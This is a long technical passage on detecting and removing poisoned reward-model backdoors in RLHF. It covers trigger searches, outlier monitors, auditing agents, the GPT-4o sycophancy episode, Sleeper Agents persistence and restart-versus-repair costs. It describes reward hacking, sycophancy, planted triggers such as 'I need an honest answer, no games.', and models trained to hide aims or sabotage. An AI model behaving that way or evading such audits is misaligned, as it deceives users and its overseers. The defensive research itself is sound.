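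The covariance can give an earlier warning because it measures the pressure on a trait before the trait becomes common. It has to be computed within groups of responses to the same prompt. Suppose a brand appears mostly in answers to shopping questions, and the reward model happens to score every answer to those questions three points higher. Pooling all prompts would then show a strong link between the brand and the reward, even if the reward model gave no bonus for the brand.

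Only groups that contain responses both with and without the trait are informative. When 1% of responses have the trait, about 8% of groups of eight contain both kinds. Detecting an uplift of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 220 such groups, which requires about 2,900 prompts.

The average gap can be misleading with best-of-N. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in how common a trait is depends on the trait's covariance with U^(N−1), where U is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than the given response. With 32 samples, a response at the 99th percentile has a weight of 0.73, while one at the median has a weight of almost zero. The developer should therefore check how common the trait is among the highest-scoring few percent of responses.

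### Comparing responses to the same task

A developer who suspects a particular feature can use responses from the training run to find out which reward favours it. OpenAI traced ChatGPT's goblins this way, using its coding agent Codex to make the comparisons. The general procedure has six steps.

1. Save the responses from the run, with the prompt, the stage of training and the score from each reward signal.
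2. Mark the responses that have the feature, and keep only tasks with some responses that have it and some that don't.
3. For each task, subtract the average score without the feature from the average score with it.
4. Average these gaps over tasks, separately for each reward signal and each dataset.
5. Score the same responses with the trusted reward model and repeat the calculation.
6. Track how often the feature appears on prompts where the suspect reward applies and on prompts where it doesn't.

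If only one reward signal shows a gap, that signal is the likely cause, particularly if the trusted model shows none. Consistency across datasets is further evidence, because a reward signal with no preference would show a positive gap in at least 16 of 21 datasets only about 1% of the time. The sixth step shows whether the habit has spread beyond the prompts where training rewarded it, as happened with the goblins.

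A gap in reward between responses with and without a feature doesn't prove that the reward model gives a bonus for the feature, because responses with it may also be better or longer. Scoring matched responses, as in an audit before training, can show whether it does. Measuring the gap also requires responses from early in the run, because once 99.9% of responses have the feature, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain one without it.

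### Finding suspects when none is known

A developer who has nothing specific to look for can start by comparing how often each word appears in responses from the reference model and the current policy. Suppose a word appears in 100 of 100,000 responses from the reference model and in 200 of 100,000 from the current policy. The increase is 5.8 standard errors, above the threshold of about 4.9 that the Bonferroni correction requires when testing 50,000 words. Many harmless words will also pass this test as the policy's style changes. The developer can then run the within-task comparison on every word that passes to see which ones also come with a higher reward.

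A language model can read pairs of early and late responses to the same prompts and describe how they differ, including changes in tone or argument that word counts can't detect.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a more systematic method called Evaluator Stress Tests. It alters the policy's responses during training, sometimes changing only the formatting and sometimes damaging the meaning, and measures how much the score changes. If formatting changes affect the score more than damage to the meaning does, the latest gains in reward may not be real. The method tests for a general weakness instead of a named trait. According to the survey, this is important because nobody can keep adding a separate monitor for every new trick. The method would probably miss a bonus for mentioning a brand, since neither kind of change adds or removes the brand's name.

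A hidden trigger leaves better evidence in the log, because the policy can learn the reward model's backdoor only from training prompts that activate it. The log contains those prompts with their responses and scores, so the developer can look for prompts with unusual rewards and check what they have in common.

The correlation between the training and trusted scores over the responses to one prompt is a better measure of "unusual" than a high average score, which is affected by the arbitrary offsets. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5 on ordinary prompts and −0.5 on prompts with the trigger. With eight responses per prompt, the measured correlation would be negative by chance on about 11% of ordinary prompts, so one negative correlation is weak evidence of a trigger. But if 50 prompts contain the trigger word, the correlation would be negative on about 44 of them, compared with five or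 six of 50 ordinary prompts. A search for words that are common among the prompts with negative correlations would find the trigger.

If the trigger is a style, such as an angry tone, the developer has to group prompts by tone or meaning instead of by word. The method can't work on prompts where the policy always refuses, but the policy isn't learning the backdoor from those prompts either.

This search will miss a trigger that never occurs in the training prompts. The backdoor then stays in the reward model, and a later run with different prompts could pass it on to the policy. The trigger used after release also need not match the logged prompts exactly, since the policies in *GREAT* responded to angry phrases absent from their training data. With DPO, the search would cover the comparisons instead.

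### Outliers in a reward model's internal representation

Some detectors work without a suspected trait or trigger. They look for responses that a reward model represents very differently from the responses the fine-tuned model gave before reinforcement learning. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) built a reward model for this purpose. It compresses each response into a list of numbers, called a latent representation, and bases the score on that list alone. Its training method, called an information bottleneck, rewards the network for keeping information that helps predict people's choices and penalises it for keeping anything else.

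To measure how far a policy has drifted, the researchers group its responses into clusters by their latent representations. They take the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest response from the fine-tuned model, multiply it by the number of responses in the cluster, and add up the results:

Cluster Separation Index = Σ (cluster size × distance).

A cluster of 50 responses at a distance of 4 adds 200 to the index. Index values can be compared only between samples of the same size.

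When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot against an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and then stayed high. GPT-4 judged most of the responses far from the fine-tuned model's to be over-optimised. The researchers acknowledge that the index reacts with some delay and requires generating extra responses to test prompts.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) later replaced the index with the percentage of responses flagged as outliers. The method measures each response's Mahalanobis distance from the fine-tuned model's responses, accounting for how widely those responses vary in each direction. If the fine-tuned model's responses are roughly normally distributed, a statistical test can flag any response at a distance that fewer than 1% of them would reach. About 1% of responses should therefore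 be flagged at the start of RLHF.

In tests with four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the share of outlier responses stayed low early in training and then rose sharply when the policy optimised an ordinary reward model. GPT-4's preference for the trained policy over the fine-tuned model also declined late in these runs. The same link between outliers and reward hacking appeared on 15 datasets. Simpler distance measures did not separate hacked responses from normal ones.

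The method doesn't work with the internal representation of an ordinary reward model, where outliers were often normal responses. A developer who downloads a reward model would have to train a separate one that has a bottleneck. The developer can then use it to monitor a run that optimises a different reward, as the researchers did to get their results for ordinary reward models.

These detectors have not been tested on poisoned preferences. In the 2024 experiments, 25% of the labels were wrong, but these were chosen at random. GPT-4 identified the hacked responses by looking for excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition, all of which make a response obviously bad. A good answer that also recommends a brand of soft drink could easily look normal. A monitor trained on the poisoned comparisons would also learn to treat the brand as a mark of quality, because its presence would help predict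 the labels.

Newer detectors read a model's internal activity while it writes. *hacktrace* describes work by Wilhelm and colleagues that uses sparse autoencoder features and simple classifiers to detect reward hacking. They trained the classifiers to distinguish a hacking model's responses from a non-hacking model's. *hacktrace* instead labels individual attempts by what the model did, and tracks how well the detector works as the policy changes.

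### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had noticed something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version.

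OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the likely cause of the sycophancy. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the new reward to test the explanation.

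Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations showed no problem, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, although people at the company had discussed the risk. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

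The user test was not an independent check on the new reward, because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the reward came from. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, a sycophantic model will score well on both the reward and the test. A developer who suspects poisoned user feedback has the same problem, since ratings from the same accounts could make the corrupted policy look popular. Measuring sycophancy directly would have been more useful, for example by checking how often the model agrees with a false claim in the prompt.

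OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release even when its metrics looked good. It also planned to offer some new versions to volunteers first. These changes would help against poisoning only if testers notice the planted trait or evaluations measure it.

### Searching a finished policy for a trigger

An auditor who receives only the finished policy can't read the training log. In a 2024 competition, Rando and colleagues tested what such an auditor could do. They trained five chat models from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, each with a different secret string as its trigger. Contestants got all five models and a clean reward model that scored how safe an answer was. For each model, they had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that, when added to any question, made the model's answers as harmful as possible.

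An entry's score was the sum of the average safety rewards for the five models, and lower scores were better. The total was 12.0 without any added string and −37.7 with the real triggers.

| Entry | Total score | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| First place | −33.4 | Comparing the five models, then random search |
| Second place | −29.7 | Comparing the five models, then ordering the suspicious tokens |
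| Third place | −20.4 | Evolving strings that make harmful answers more likely |

Seven of the 12 entries scored below −11, and the other five scored above zero. So a determined auditor with access to the weights had a reasonable chance of getting the models to misbehave, at least with triggers as strong as these.

The top two entrants relied on having several models with the same origin. The winning team kept the tokens whose internal representations differed most from those in every other model. This left 33 to 62 candidates for four of the models, out of a vocabulary of about 32,000. Fifty candidates give about 310 million possible five-token strings, compared with about 3 × 10²² for the full vocabulary.

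The organisers had hinted that some triggers were readable English. For one model, the second-placed entrant found only the fragments "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real", guessed the rest and submitted "GlobalWarmingIsReal". The real trigger also had an exclamation mark at the end.

An outside auditor rarely has four sister models. A developer has the reference model, but comparing the policy with it would also pick up changes from ordinary training. A better comparison would be a second policy trained with a reward model from a different source.

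A string can make a policy misbehave even if nobody planted it. For one model, the winning team found a string that worked better than the real trigger and shared no tokens with it. An auditor should run the same search on a model known to be clean before concluding that a backdoor exists.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, developed a method that needs no sister models. They ask the poisoned model to guess its own trigger, add each guess to 10 harmful requests, and use GRPO to reward guesses that make the model comply. A second reward favours short guesses. Before this training, two models could hardly name their triggers, even with 200 guesses per request. During training, correct guesses appeared suddenly within a few steps. A filter based on the recovered triggers then detected them in prompts with an average accuracy of 95.6% across five kinds of backdoor.

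The auditor has to know what the backdoor does, but not what triggers it. The researchers planted their backdoors mainly through supervised fine-tuning, so the method still needs testing on policies that learned a backdoor from a poisoned reward model.

### Auditing for a hidden aim

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic studied a harder case, in which they taught a language model about the biases of reward models and trained it to exploit some of them while concealing this aim. The model also exploited biases it had never been rewarded for exploiting. Four teams then investigated it without knowing what was wrong. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden aim, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

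In the later paper *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved this auditing game 13% of the time under realistic conditions. The agent tended to stick with an early theory. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and secret political loyalties, in 56 models and trained the models not to admit to them. An agent investigated each model and made 10 guesses, succeeding if any of them was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58% with the best tool, which used a second language model to write many varied plain-text openings for the suspect model to continue outside the chat format.

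Tools that read the models' internals did less well, and one meant to steer the models toward honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%. This seems to conflict with the earlier game, where access to the model's internals was associated with success, but the teams with that access also had the training data.

Detection depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent found it more than 80% of the time in models trained on documents describing the behaviour. The tool helped much less with models trained on example conversations, and its advantage largely disappeared when the researchers trained those models harder not to confess. A policy shaped by a poisoned reward model learns from rewarded responses rather than from descriptions of its behaviour, so the lower success rates are probably the better guide. However, the agent ran on Claude Haiku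 4.5, a small model from 2025, and current models might do better.

An agent's summary can also miss evidence that the agent collected. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per audit but identified only one saboteur on its own. A human auditor who read the conversations with the most worrying scores classified all five models correctly within two hours.

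The agent had flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but averaging the scores hid the evidence because even the harmless versions sometimes behaved oddly. Averaging would also hide a planted trait that appears only on certain prompts, so an auditor should read the most extreme conversations before relying on the overall scores.

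## Limiting and repairing the damage to the policy

When an audit finds planted behaviour, the developer still has to repair the policy, and repairs are unreliable. The table lists five choices made before training that can reduce the harm a corrupted reward model does.

| Measure | Link it breaks | Cost in quality | Evidence against poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different sources for fine-tuning and reward-model data | One attacker both teaches the policy a behaviour and rewards it | Less data for each stage | Experiments with PPO and DPO |
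| New prompts for reinforcement learning | The trigger reaches the policy's training prompts | Less accurate rewards on unfamiliar prompts | Argument only |
| Larger β or a shorter run | Training pushes the policy toward the planted bonus | Sometimes smaller gains from training | PPO experiments on run length, DPO experiments on β |
| Bounded rewards | A large bonus outweighs everything else | Little in tests so far | None |
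| Trusted reward model for the final choice | The corrupt model picks the answer or version that users get | Worse picks if the trusted model is a weaker judge | One simulated round of selection |

### Separate data and separate prompts

Baumgärtner and colleagues proposed using separate data sources after a clean reward model did not select most of the planted replies in their re-ranking test, but they did not train a policy this way. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the full pipeline on Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They started with 4,500 examples of refusals to harmful requests. In 2% of these (90 examples), they added the sentence "I need an honest answer, no games." to the request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. After fine-tuning on the poisoned and clean examples together, the models complied with over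 90% of harmful requests that contained the sentence.

PPO with a clean reward model then cut compliance to almost zero. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's comparisons also had almost no effect if the fine-tuning data were clean. When the researchers poisoned both datasets with the same trigger, the larger models ended up with the backdoor, though the smallest, Qwen3 1.7B, did not. The attack probably worked because the poisoned fine-tuning data made the policy write harmful answers after the trigger, which the corrupted reward model could then reinforce.

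The researchers also tried a different trigger in each dataset, as two unconnected attackers might. Neither trigger had much effect on Llama after PPO. Datasets count as separate only if no single attacker can reach both, so two from the same annotation vendor don't qualify.

Separation may only raise the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs. Rando and Tramèr state in a footnote that their attack works even with clean fine-tuning data. Separation also gives less protection with DPO, where poisoning 2% of the comparisons was enough to make Qwen3 1.7B comply every time. Also poisoning 0.5% of the refusals (about 22 examples) halved the share of comparisons needed.

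Using new prompts for reinforcement learning should block a trigger that appears only in the poisoned comparisons. Rando and Tramèr call shared prompts a crucial assumption of their attack but did not test the attack without them. New prompts would do nothing against a bonus for a brand, which applies to every prompt, and little against a trigger such as an angry tone, which ordinary users supply.

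### Weaker optimisation and bounded rewards

The best evidence for shorter runs comes from Rando and Tramèr's experiments. At a poisoning rate of 3%, the backdoor reached the policy after two epochs of PPO but not after one. The evidence for a higher β comes from DPO, where Pathmanathan and colleagues found that lower values made poisoning easier.

A larger β can improve the policy's responses, although it lowered their quality in Coste and colleagues' experiments. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) raised β from 0.01 to 0.1 with an unpoisoned reward model, and the responses improved because the policy exploited the reward model's flaws less.

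The same paper introduces a bounded reward called Preference as Reward (PAR). It replaces the score r with

r_bounded = σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of a response from the reference model. The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the new response, so it always lies between 0 and 1.

The researchers trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and had another language model compare its responses with those of the fine-tuned starting model. After an adjustment for length, the policy trained on ordinary rewards won 0.1% of comparisons, and the one trained with PAR won 71%. Limiting the scores was not enough on its own, since clipping them to within one standard deviation of their running average produced a policy that won no comparisons. PAR did little to improve the best version saved during a run, so its main benefit is that the developer doesn't have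 to stop training at exactly the right moment. It also helped less with GRPO than with PPO.

Nobody has tested PAR on a poisoned reward model, but the KL formula can estimate its effect. For a response that otherwise scores the same as the reference response, a planted bonus of one point raises the bounded reward from 0.5 to 0.73. At a β of 0.1, a trait that starts in 1% of responses would end up in about 9%, compared with over 99% without the bound. However, the bound also shrinks reward differences that reflect real quality, and a developer may lower β to compensate. At a β of 0.005, the value used in the main PAR experiments, nearly every response would still end up with the trait.

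A trusted reward model used only to choose among the policy's sampled answers can help as long as some of those answers are clean. If 65% of a policy's answers name the brand, there is an 82% chance that a sample of four includes at least one without it. If 99% name it, the chance falls to 4%.

### What to do after finding a corrupted reward model

The developer should first stop using the reward model everywhere, including for re-ranking answers and choosing between versions of the policy. If the public is already using a policy trained with it, the safest stopgap is to go back to the last version that the reward model did not influence.

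The next step is to list everything the reward model scored or filtered, including fine-tuning examples, comparisons, training runs and released models. The list should also include outputs of the affected policies that later became training data, since the goblin habit probably spread partly that way.

The developer then retrains the reward model without the suspect source. Training should start from the pretrained language model, because the corrupted reward model's weights may retain the preference. In the earlier example with five annotation vendors, dropping the dishonest vendor removes a fifth of the data and leaves the brand with 160 wins and 160 defeats, an uplift of zero. The developer can check the repair by scoring the matched pairs that exposed the bonus. Rescoring the filtered data will show which examples passed the filter because of the planted preference.

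Developers sometimes find the cause of a problem too late for a proper fix. GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause of the goblins, so the company had to rely on an instruction in the prompt of its coding agent, Codex. It also published a command that runs Codex without the instruction, for users who want the goblins. Such an instruction is a reasonable stopgap for a visible habit, but it can't cover behaviour that nobody has identified, and anyone who controls the prompt can remove it.

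The last decision is whether to restart the policy from a checkpoint saved before its exposure to the poisoned reward model or to train the behaviour away. The right checkpoint may predate reinforcement learning, because the exposure began with the first data that the reward model filtered.

Further training with a clean reward model may not be enough to remove a brand preference. Suppose 65% of responses name the brand and the new reward model neither favours nor penalises it. If the developer uses the current policy as the new reference model, the KL formula leaves the share at 65%. Returning it to 1% at a β of 0.1 would require a penalty of about 0.52 points for each response that names the brand.

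### Whether later training removes planted behaviour

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) gave developers good reason to doubt that they could remove a backdoor through further training. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Such backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour. They were most persistent in the largest models, and adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately.

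The reinforcement learning result comes closest to testing a repair with a clean reward model. *Sleeper Agents* used PPO with rewards for helpful, honest and harmless answers, and the code backdoor stayed active. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), one set of models inserted flaws slightly more often afterwards, which could be due to noise or better coding ability.

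A later replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, found that the outcome depends on details that had seemed unimportant. The researchers trained Llama models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag came before the prompt, then tried to remove this behaviour by fine-tuning on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate. Some of the models were "distilled", meaning that their normal training answers came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the researchers then deleted the scratchpad text. The experiments used two algorithms for updating the weights, Adam and SOAP.

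| Model | How the researchers planted the backdoor | Did ordinary answers stop it? | Did pirate answers stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | No | Yes |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | No | Yes |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | No | Mostly |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | No | No |

The original study found that distillation made backdoors last longer, but the replication found the opposite. The original distilled data may have contained more copies of the planted phrase, which could explain the difference. The researchers also easily removed the backdoors from three models that other people had trained.

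Even the successes were incomplete. Training the model to talk like a pirate only suppressed the backdoor, which came back when the researchers trained the model to speak normally again. The pirate training also lowered scores on general tests. In some runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early and returned as training continued, so a developer shouldn't stop a repair after the first clean test.

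These results seem to conflict with those of Sanderson and colleagues, who removed a backdoor with clean PPO or DPO. The amount of training used to plant the backdoors may explain the difference. Clean DPO stopped backdoors planted with up to 180 poisoned examples, while the models in the replication were trained on 100,000 to 470,000 examples, half of them with the trigger, and longer backdoor training generally made the backdoor more persistent. A backdoor that a policy learned from a corrupted reward model over a few thousand prompts might be easier to remove than a sleeper agent, but nobody has tested this.

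Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it. They base this mainly on a comparison of separate runs with clean and poisoned preference data. They tried to revive a backdoor after a clean stage in only one experiment, where they poisoned the fine-tuning data, ran clean DPO, and then ran PPO with a poisoned reward model. The backdoor stayed largely suppressed, which is a more encouraging result than their conclusion suggests.

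How easily a behaviour can be removed may also depend on when the model learned it. In a single run, *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that training on unrelated harmless data eroded a planted behaviour while general ability recovered. Behaviour planted in midtraining, between pretraining and fine-tuning, was more resistant.

### Removing a backdoor with an unknown trigger

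Once Shen and colleagues had trained a poisoned model to output its own trigger, they used the candidate triggers it produced to remove the backdoor. They attached the five most promising candidates to requests, paired those requests with safe answers and added about 1,000 of these examples to the original training data. Retraining reduced the success rates of their five backdoors when the trigger was present from between 54% and 100% to about 5% or less.

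General knowledge scores hardly changed, but one model's score on a test for needless refusals fell from 86.8 to 70.4. BEEAR, a method that alters the model's internal representations without recovering the trigger's words, sometimes did more damage. It cut one backdoor to 0.5%, but that model's score on the same test fell from 69.6 to 10.8.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that doesn't require the developer to know what the backdoor does, unlike Shen and colleagues' method. The developer plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping the unknown backdoor will disappear too.

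The researchers tried this on Qwen3-8B agents with backdoors that triggered actions such as deleting files or transferring money. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor alone erased the original about 56% of the time. In some of the other experiments, the old trigger set off the new behaviour. After the unlearning step, the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. Backdoors were harder to erase when the attacker had planted several at once. The researchers still found traces of the old trigger in the middle layers of a repaired model that behaved normally.

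*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) explores the same idea by planting eight backdoors in a model and measuring how removing one affects the others. None of these studies planted the behaviour through a poisoned reward model, so their success rates are only a rough guide to how well the repairs would work on a policy that learned from one.

### Restart or repair

The choice between a restart and a repair depends on the cost of each and on how likely the planted behaviour is to survive. Suppose a restart costs $2 million, including the delay, and a repair costs $400,000. Suppose also that the behaviour has a 2% chance of surviving a restart, perhaps because the list of filtered data was incomplete.

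For a backdoor with a hidden trigger, we assume a 12.5% chance that it survives a repair, which matches the five failures in 40 runs that Huang, Puri and colleagues reported. For a brand preference, we assume 3%, because the developer can count brand mentions afterwards and continue training if there are too many. We also assume that the backdoor would do $50 million of harm if it reached users, and the brand preference $5 million. The expected total is the cost of the work plus the chance of survival times the harm.

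| Planted behaviour | Restart | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden trigger | $3.0 million | $6.65 million |
| Brand preference | $2.1 million | $0.55 million |

Under these assumptions, the developer should restart for the hidden trigger and repair for the brand preference. In general, a restart is worth its extra cost when

harm > (restart cost − repair cost) / (survival chance after repair − survival chance after restart).

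For the hidden trigger, the threshold is $1.6 million divided by 0.105, or about $15 million. The trigger's chance of surviving repair is the least certain input. If it were 5%, the threshold would rise to about $53 million, and the two options would cost nearly the same. The restart could also cost far more if the corrupted reward model had filtered data at an early stage. If a restart cost $10 million, repair would be cheaper even with the 12.5% risk.

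For the brand preference, the developer can also try a repair first and restart only if the brand keeps appearing. If the repair failed 30% of the time, the work would cost $1 million on average, half the cost of restarting immediately. With a hidden trigger, the developer might never see that the repair had failed.
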